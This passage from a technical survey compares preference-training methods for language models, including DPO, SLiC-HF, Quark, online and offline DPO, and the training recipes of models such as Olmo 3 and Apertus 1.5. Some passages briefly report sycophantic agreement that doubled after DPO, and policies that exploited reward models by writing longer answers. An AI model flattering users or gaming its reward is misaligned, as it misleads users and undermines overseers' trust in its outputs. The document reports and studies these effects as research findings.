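SLiC-HF has the same weakness, and summaries from its direct form grew longer throughout training. A well-fitted Chain of Hindsight model would write dialogue replies of about 80 tokens, the average length of the chosen replies. Quark is also protected at first, but can lose that protection over repeated rounds if its scorer gives long answers higher scores.

### The cost of never pushing a response down

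Quark and Chain of Hindsight avoid several of these faults by giving up direct negative examples, but two results suggest that such examples are useful. SLiC-HF outperformed fine-tuning on the best of eight samples, and Quark's text improved when Lu and colleagues added unlikelihood training.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined what the push against rejected responses contributes to DPO. They took the finished model's answers to new prompts and checked, at earlier points in training, whether each half of the loss was moving the model towards or away from those answers.

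On prompts from a different dataset, raising the probability of chosen responses early in training moved the model towards its final answers, while lowering the probability of rejected responses moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Both updates were still useful when they moved the model away from its final answers, because removing the push against rejected responses early on reduced the win rate, as did removing the push towards chosen responses later.

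These results qualify the squeezing account, which describes a single update and doesn't predict the effect of negative examples over a whole training run. Wang and colleagues then gave chosen responses more weight at the start of training and rejected ones more weight at the end. This schedule beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval with all three models they tried, the largest with 8 billion parameters. On this evidence, dropping negative examples altogether would avoid displacement but reduce quality somewhat, particularly on prompts unlike the training data.

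## Why do fresh samples and a separate reward model help?

Offline training doesn't score the policy's own responses. The obvious remedy is to sample new responses during training and score them with a reward model, but why this works is less obvious. The reward model often learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would use, and no person rates the new samples. By the data processing inequality from information theory, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training pairs do, and sampling from the policy doesn't add any.

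*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if three conditions hold: the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express exactly the same reward functions, training finds the exact optimum, and the network can represent the resulting policy. This is true however few preference pairs there are and however little of the response space they cover.

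The researchers then ran the comparison on TL;DR with Pythia models. Both versions used the DPO loss and the same starting model, settings and number of training steps. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both versions had fewer human comparisons. One online round also improved a model that had already finished DPO training. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail in practice.

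### Same loss, different responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO's loss throughout and changed only where the responses came from. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters to relabel four datasets: TL;DR, the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's data, and votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained the offline policies directly on these pairs. For the online policies, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label new pairs written by the current policy. The 11-billion-parameter model also judged both kinds of policy against a fixed, strong policy.

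In both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the fine-tuned starting model. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally had higher win rates. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, most clearly for summaries and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues tried many offline settings and only one online setting.

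They then tested several possible explanations. An online run produces a wide variety of responses as the policy changes, so they saved every pair from such a run and trained a new policy on them offline. They shuffled the pairs first, because training on them in their original order would reproduce the online run. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where they closed most of the gap. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy. A policy seems to learn the most from a pair while it would still write similar responses.

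Offline training on response pairs from the finished online policy, which was much stronger, raised the offline policy only slightly above its starting point. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

Higher accuracy at ranking pairs did not mean better responses either. Offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed at around 50% or below, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

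When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, online training still led on every dataset they reported except Chatbot Arena. But shuffled online data now did about as well as online training, so the variety of the data may explain online training's lead with this loss. A contrastive loss may need fresher data because making a response less likely does little to improve a policy that already no longer generates it.

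Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly. Tang and colleagues concluded from these results that sampling from the current policy is important in itself. Their experiments show more clearly when this sampling helps than why it does. They also used a simulated rater and models that were already behind the state of the art in 2024.

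### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline contrastive methods are certain to reach the best policy only if the data have global coverage. Roughly, this means the data include enough of every response that any candidate policy might be likely to produce. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, mainly of responses that are likely under policies near the reference model.

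The difference comes from the KL penalty. An online method measures this penalty on the policy's own responses, while DPO regularizes the policy towards the reference model only on responses in the dataset.

To address missing coverage, Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on samples from the policy, which don't need to be judged. HyPO did better than DPO in their experiments, but Swamy and colleagues note that adding such a penalty does not fully close the gap to online training. They also point to SimPO, which performs well without explicitly keeping the policy close to a reference model. Missing coverage therefore probably accounts for only some of the gap.

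Coverage can also improve as a model trains. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves, for a simplified policy and Bradley-Terry preferences, that with large enough batches each on-policy DPO update produces a policy whose samples cover the target better. The next batch is then more informative. But if the labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, better coverage does not remove that model's mistakes from the labels.

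That matters most when the highest-scoring responses are unlike anything in the original data. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that online methods have their largest advantage then. But the reward model must score unfamiliar text accurately, which raises the question of why it would be more reliable on such text than the policy.

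### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a summary, all trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs: an ordinary reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and the summary's log-probability under the policy without a reference model. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences best and DPO's implicit reward worst. The order was the same when they used each scorer to pick the best of many new summaries.

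Their explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction.

1. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for both.
2. If a fairly simple rule explains people's preferences, the reward model can approximate it from a limited number of pairs.
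3. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy under that rule, so only policies that are best for some simple rule are candidates.
4. DPO fits the policy directly. It has to search all the policies that the network can express, including many that fit the pairs without following any simple rule, and so it needs more data.

In this account, the reward model's bias toward simple rules excludes most policies before the search begins, so sampling doesn't have to create information. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO-style training would find the same policy as RLHF if it could search only the policies in step 3, provided that the network can represent that policy. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except to train a reward model first and then optimise the policy against it.

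Several results fit the argument. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely raised the win rate, so the benefit does not seem to come from extra examples making the search easier. Online training improved a DPO model even when all the original summaries came from a single model, so the reward model's advantage doesn't depend on diverse data.

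The theory predicts that the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording appears in the same order in a human-written one. To predict this score, a judge would have to learn the human-written summary of every post, and a model that had learned them could copy them out. A second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the model could still improve, but online training brought no gain.

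Both results fit the theory, but they could also have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. On ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate, and poor labels would make online training useless under any theory.

### What each model can represent

Shi and colleagues, whose work on limited policies was discussed earlier under DPO, also worked out what happens when the reward model is limited. The table compares RLHF with offline DPO when both have unlimited data.

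| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO as good or better |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF as good or better | Either can win |

When the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. When only the policy is limited, online DPO can still fall short of RLHF, even if its sampling scheme is designed to match the RLHF objective. So fresh samples don't always make up for the lack of a separate reward model.

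Small experiments with GPT-2 Large followed this pattern. RLHF beat online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and supplied the true reward, but online DPO won when they left the whole policy trainable and trained only the last layers of the reward model. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* reports a similar result for models trained to copy an expert model. If the student could represent the expert's policy, offline training was enough to match the expert on arithmetic puzzles and reasoning tasks.

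Shi and colleagues also explain why a policy has more to learn than a reward model of the same size. Consider a two-token response that earns a reward of 1 if it ends well and 0 otherwise. After one opening token the reference model ends well 90% of the time, and after another it does so 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy makes the first opening about 2.2 times as likely, relative to the second, as the reference model does:

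$$\frac{0.9e + 0.1}{0.1e + 0.9} \approx 2.2$$

A reward model only has to recognise a good ending, but the policy has to learn how often each opening leads to one. That frequency depends on how the reference model tends to continue the opening, as well as on the reward.

This makes DPO less efficient with limited data, at least in a simplified two-token task. Suppose text has $d$ measurable features, only $k$ of which affect the reward, and there are $n$ preference pairs. The reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's can't shrink faster than $d/n$ once $n$ is large. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error would be about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

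That result assumes that the reward model can search for the best small set of features, which is usually impractical. The error bound for a practical method shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and it is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies. The proof therefore applies more to ideal reward learning than to ordinary reward learning. However, in an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO when data were scarce.

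### Using the judge without sampling

If separate reward models learn preferences more accurately, offline training could use one too. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, do this with a method called DP3O. They first train a preference model on the fixed pairs. For each pair, it estimates the probability $\hat p$ that a rater would prefer the chosen response. DP3O then replaces the all-or-nothing label in the DPO loss with a softer target $q$:

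$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[q\log p_\theta + (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta)\big], \qquad q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that DPO's implicit reward gives to the recorded choice, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\hat p = 0.7$, the loss is lowest when the chosen response leads by 0.85 points of implicit reward. If the lead grows beyond that, the gradient reverses and shrinks it, whereas ordinary DPO with a single label would keep increasing it.

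Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-2.8B with Anthropic's dialogue data. They used a Mistral-7B reward model instead of human raters, both to label the pairs and to judge the results. They also ran three rounds of iterative DPO, once with the separate preference model as the judge and once with DPO's own implicit reward. Each figure is the average of the win rates against the starting model's replies and the dataset's chosen replies.

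| | Original pairs | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| **No separate preference model** | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% |
| **Separate preference model** | 68.0% (DP3O) | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |

Fresh samples alone added 3.5 points to DPO's win rate, and the separate reward model alone added 4.7. Together they added 9.4. DP3O closed only half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO in this test, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to iterative DPO. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. Also using soft targets on the fresh samples raised the win rate to 74.3%.

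Soft labels alone are not enough. Giving every pair the same soft label lowered the win rate below DPO's, so the preference model must be adding something specific to each pair. Part of its advantage may be that it is harder to overfit. When trained on pairs with random labels, DPO fitted nearly all of them within three passes through the data, while the separate model stayed at chance.

Sampling can make results worse when the judge is unreliable. With 30% of the training labels flipped, DP3O scored 59.6%, iterative DPO 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, below DPO's 37.6%, because each new round trained on more of the judge's mistakes.

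The gains were smaller on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O's length-corrected win rate was 2.5 points higher than DPO's for Mistral 7B and 1.1 points higher for Llama 3 8B. The DPO scores came from Meng and colleagues' experiments.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly true. Tang and colleagues used the same separate preference model to label the shuffled data and the online run's samples, but offline training on the shuffled data still lagged, so a separate judge was not sufficient in their experiment. Zhang and colleagues kept the sampling the same and changed the judge, which made a difference of six points, so fresh samples were not sufficient either.

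Researchers could measure how much each contributes by repeating the four-way comparison in the last table with several model sizes, amounts of data and kinds of task, and with people as the final judges. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the separate model should help most on long tasks that are easy to check, and its advantage should disappear once there are enough human comparisons. If coverage is the main problem, DPO with broad data and a KL penalty on its own samples should catch up. If the policy network is too limited, a larger one should be enough. If freshness matters in itself, new samples should help even when the judge makes no mistakes.

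There is already some evidence on freshness, from experiments in which the offline and online versions used the same judge.

### Running DPO in a loop

DPO's loss works with responses from any source, so nothing prevents a developer from supplying new ones during training. The loop has four steps.

1. A copy of the current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A judge scores them. This can be a reward model or, for mathematics, a program that checks the final answer.
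3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring response to the same prompt form a preference pair.
4. The policy takes $s$ training steps on such pairs with the DPO loss. Its new weights then replace those of the copy that writes responses, and the loop starts again.

Online DPO refreshes the copy after every step, so $s = 1$. Iterative DPO normally uses a whole dataset, or a large part of it, between refreshes. Semi-online DPO lies between the two. If the copy is never refreshed, training is offline.

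In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied $s$ while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used an answer checker for mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter reward model for open-ended requests. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard.

| Copy refreshed | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
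|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them every step, which agrees with the finding that light shuffling does no harm. Open-ended requests needed fresher samples, perhaps because that run had only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them every 32 steps. Refreshing every five steps still gave most of the benefit.

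The answer checker makes almost no mistakes, yet offline DPO still scored five points lower with it on MATH500. Better judging can't explain that difference, so fresh samples seem to help in themselves. But these experiments don't solve the original puzzle, because both judges added information that was not in a fixed set of preference pairs.

DPO in a loop also did about as well as GRPO, although it still uses the same supervised loss. Much of reinforcement learning's advantage over offline DPO may therefore come from sampling rather than from its update. There are exceptions, such as the competition programming experiments in which iterative DPO did worse than plain fine-tuning.

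Refreshing the copy less often saves time, because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues. But the loop brings back some of the instability of reinforcement learning. On mathematics, responses could become very short and accuracy could fall if the reference model was not refreshed along with the copy. On open-ended requests, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues dealt with this by using a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints. In the mathematics runs, the familiar drop in the probability of chosen responses was small, and adding a fine-tuning term to prevent it brought no benefit.

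Quark already used this loop in 2022, with reward tokens instead of preference pairs, and it also performed much worse without fresh samples.

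## Which of these methods do model developers use, and when?

Of the four methods, developers of open models mainly use DPO. They run it after supervised fine-tuning, usually in addition to reinforcement learning. It is harder to know what closed laboratories use, because many don't publish their training recipes. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) note in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that the data and methods behind models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 remain opaque.

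### Between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 went through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI added a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that stage, a program scores each response, for example by comparing its final answer with the correct one, so no reward model is needed.

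The institute also tried PPO with a reward model in place of DPO. With little tuning, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The developers therefore kept DPO for training on preferences and used PPO mainly with verifiable rewards.

The institute's later Olmo 3 models (*Olmo 3*, 2025) kept this order but used DPO for a different purpose, to improve reasoning. Developers had seen preference training as a way to match human taste, and most recent open models that reason at length before answering had skipped it. The fine-tuned Olmo 3 model had stopped benefiting from imitation, and further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, made it worse. The same answers helped when they were the chosen half of preference pairs, with answers from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected half. Nobody judged the individual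 pairs, because the stronger model's answer always counted as chosen.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. This could work because whatever the two responses have in common largely cancels in DPO's gradient, leaving the features that separate strong answers from weak ones. Imitating a strong model, by contrast, copies its faults as well as its strengths.

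The table shows scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think after each stage.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, open-ended requests | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval, instructions a program can check | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

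DPO accounted for nearly all the improvement in programming and most of the improvement on AIME and AlpacaEval. It lowered scores on MATH and IFEval by two points each, but reinforcement learning then raised both above their levels before DPO. Reinforcement learning also produced larger gains after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. The developers had to limit the amount of preference data because stopping early was important for good results.

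These scores don't measure sycophantic agreement, or going along with users to please them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The model's DPO data combined 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 longer conversations. Training on only the judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training on only the strong-against-weak pairs.

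AMD's Instella-MoE reused Olmo 3's reasoning pairs and order of stages, but at first DPO made it less accurate than it had been after fine-tuning. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so a router sends each token to 6 of 64 specialised subnetworks, called experts. During earlier training, a load-balancing mechanism spreads tokens evenly across the experts. Liu and colleagues found that leaving this mechanism on during DPO changed the top-choice expert for 54% of tokens. Turning it off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then improved response quality without harming reasoning. The same recipe had not caused this problem in a model without experts.

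### The Apertus 1.5 experiments

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of tuning DPO for Apertus 1.5, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Unlike Olmo 3, both models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards before DPO.

For offline training, the developers took only the prompts from Olmo 3's preference data. They generated new responses to each prompt with 24 models of 0.5 to 675 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B scored the responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. This gave 245,898 pairs, with average scores of 4.90 for chosen responses and 1.13 for rejected ones. Qwen3-235B had also written 21.6% of the chosen responses,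 so it may have favoured its own style.

The first search covered 60 combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size for standard offline DPO, with each run starting from the earlier Apertus 1.0 8B. The best run used $\beta = 0.05$, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and batches of 512 pairs. It raised the average over 16 benchmarks from 47.8 to 51.9. The ten best runs were within half a point of each other and included all three batch sizes, so batch size seems to matter little. Nine of the ten used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ or $10^{-6}$, and none used a $\beta$ of 0.5 or more.

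A length-normalised version, which divides $\beta$ by the number of tokens in each response, did better. With $\beta = 25$, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and batches of 128, it reached 53.4. For a 250-token response, this gives an effective $\beta$ of 0.1, a common value in standard DPO. Raising $\beta$ to 50 or 100 reduced the gain. At the highest learning rate in the main search, $\beta = 25$ was the only setting that improved on the fine-tuned model. This is consistent with the DPO loss, whose gradient shrinks sooner when $\beta$ is larger.

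For online DPO, in which a judge ranks responses from the current policy, the developers fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 and used 256 prompts per step. On an intermediate version of Apertus 1.5 8B, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ raised the average by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 points at $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and 3.2 at $1 \times 10^{-5}$. A software error made these runs sample from the starting policy throughout, so they were closer to SLiC-HF's sample-rank form than to online training.

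The developers then compared ways of combining offline and online DPO on another intermediate 8B version. The mixture adds 256 offline pairs to every online step.

| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Both combinations beat either method alone. But when the developers repeated the comparison on the final fine-tuned 8B checkpoints, online DPO matched the mixture, so they chose online DPO because it was simpler.

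With the settings used for the 8B model, online DPO cut a 70-billion-parameter model's average response from 280 tokens to 160, and its coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate with a larger $\beta$ avoided the damage. In Apertus 1.5 70B, short answers were a problem even before DPO, because reinforcement learning had reduced them to an average of 253 tokens. Online DPO from that checkpoint did not lengthen them (the average was 231), perhaps because the policy rarely wrote a longer answer for the judge to prefer. Offline DPO, which used responses from other models, raised the average to 501. The final 70B recipe therefore runs offline DPO before online DPO.

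| Setting | 8B, online | 70B, offline | 70B, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 25, length-normalised | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Batch size | 256 prompts | 128 pairs | 512 prompts |
| Responses sampled per prompt | 12 | None | 8 |
| Steps | 948 | 1,921 | 474 |
| Machines for training and judging | 16 + 8 | 16 | 128 + 16 |

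In the online runs, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B scores helpfulness alone. The four original scores had been so strongly correlated that one was enough.

DPO raised the average over 37 benchmarks from 49.3 to 54.8 for the 8B model and from 55.3 to 61.2 for the 70B. About a quarter of the 8B model's gain came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which its score had dropped to 27.6 during reinforcement learning and rose to 75.5 after DPO. Two chat benchmarks with AI judges supplied about a third of the 70B model's gain. Some scores fell, including the 70B model's score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, which went from 75.2 to 66.7.

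### Recipes without DPO

Amazon's Rufus-Air, a training recipe for a model with 106 billion parameters, has eight stages, none of which uses DPO. Stages whose rewards are hard to exploit come first (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, *Rufus-Air*, 2026). The last stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, using the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The developers preferred this to DPO because the reward model then scores the policy's own responses instead of a fixed dataset. They put this stage last to limit how long the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

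This final stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. Training on unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data damaged coding and instruction following, while prompts from HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, were too hard for the reward model to score reliably. The developers chose 75,815 filtered helpful-harmless prompts and ignored the human preference labels. Their published comparisons for this stage are between prompt sets, so they don't show how DPO would have performed.

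JetBrains skipped preference training for Mellum 2, its 12-billion-parameter programming model, and went straight from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts in code, mathematics, tool use and other subjects. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) say that a program can check answers to every prompt, so they didn't have to train a reward model whose errors might dominate the updates. But their scoring services include a language model that grades free-form answers, so some rewards may be less objective than this suggests.

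### Why checkable answers weaken the case for offline training

When a program can check answers, developers don't need to train a reward model, so offline DPO saves them only the work of sampling responses during training. But they lose a reliable score for each new response, and a fixed set of pairs becomes less representative of the policy's responses as the policy changes. If both answers in a pair are wrong, DPO still makes one more likely relative to the other, while a checker gives neither any credit.

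The Apertus experiments by Xu and colleagues show the difference on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit. All runs started from the same fine-tuned 8B model.

| Training | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

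Offline DPO did not improve IFEval scores, while online DPO matched reinforcement learning, even though its judge rated only helpfulness and did not run a constraint checker. For checkable tasks, these results are therefore stronger evidence against using fixed preference pairs than against DPO's loss.

Offline pairs are still useful for problems that the policy almost never solves. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. GRPO then provides no training signal, because it compares the attempts with each other. The Mellum 2 and Instella-MoE developers discard these groups of failed attempts. Pairs from stronger models can still teach the policy something about these problems, which may be one reason reinforcement learning gained more after DPO in Olmo 3.

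### DPO for a logic agent

Sequent-Prover is a family of models that translate problems into formal logic and test them with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true. To train the models, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (*Sequent-Prover*, 2026) first had a teacher model attempt each problem several times. They fine-tuned the student models on attempts that reached the right answer and supported it with a meaningful logic program, then used the same attempts as the chosen responses for DPO. The rejected responses included failed attempts, but also correct answers with weak logical support, which checking the final answer alone would miss.

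The researchers tested each model four times on 7,254 problems. The table gives the share of problems that it solved on all four attempts.

| Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9B | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 27B | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models, and DPO added one or two points. DPO also shortened the 4B model's average attempt from 13,700 tokens to 12,720.

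On five harder benchmarks, DPO raised the 4B model's share from 40.9% to 43.9%, but further fine-tuning with the same computation reached 44.0%. DPO still had higher average accuracy per attempt, at 60.3% compared with 59.1%. Part of its benefit here may therefore come from extra training rather than from the rejected attempts.

### What became of the other three

None of the public recipes for Tulu 3, Olmo 3, Instella-MoE, Apertus 1.5, Rufus-Air and Mellum 2 uses Quark, Chain of Hindsight or SLiC-HF. That doesn't rule out their use at closed laboratories.

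The idea behind Quark and Chain of Hindsight, labeling training text by quality and then prompting for high quality, has outlasted both methods. NVIDIA's SteerLM put quality scores in the prompt during fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" token in front of each segment of pretraining text, based on an automatic score, and prompted the model with the "good" token at generation time. This reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining, while performance on other tasks stayed about the same.

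The final training stage of Apertus 1.5 8B resembles Chain of Hindsight more closely. The model answers a prompt, and a judge writes feedback on how the answer could better follow the project's published principles. A frozen copy of the model then takes the prompt and feedback as input and assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the original answer. Training moves the model towards those probabilities when it is given the prompt without the feedback, so users don't have to add a label such as "Good" to their prompts.

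This stage took two hours and raised the 8B model's win rate for following the principles from 56.8% to 66.7%. The model's score on the MATH benchmark fell from 44.6 to 41.4, and its tool-use score fell from 52.9 to 48.2. The developers left the stage out of the 70B release after it hurt math performance, then traced the problem to a mismatch in tokenizer settings.

SLiC-HF is now used mainly as a baseline in papers on newer losses, such as SimPO and RePO. A later version that uses a reference model is still an option in Hugging Face's DPO trainer.
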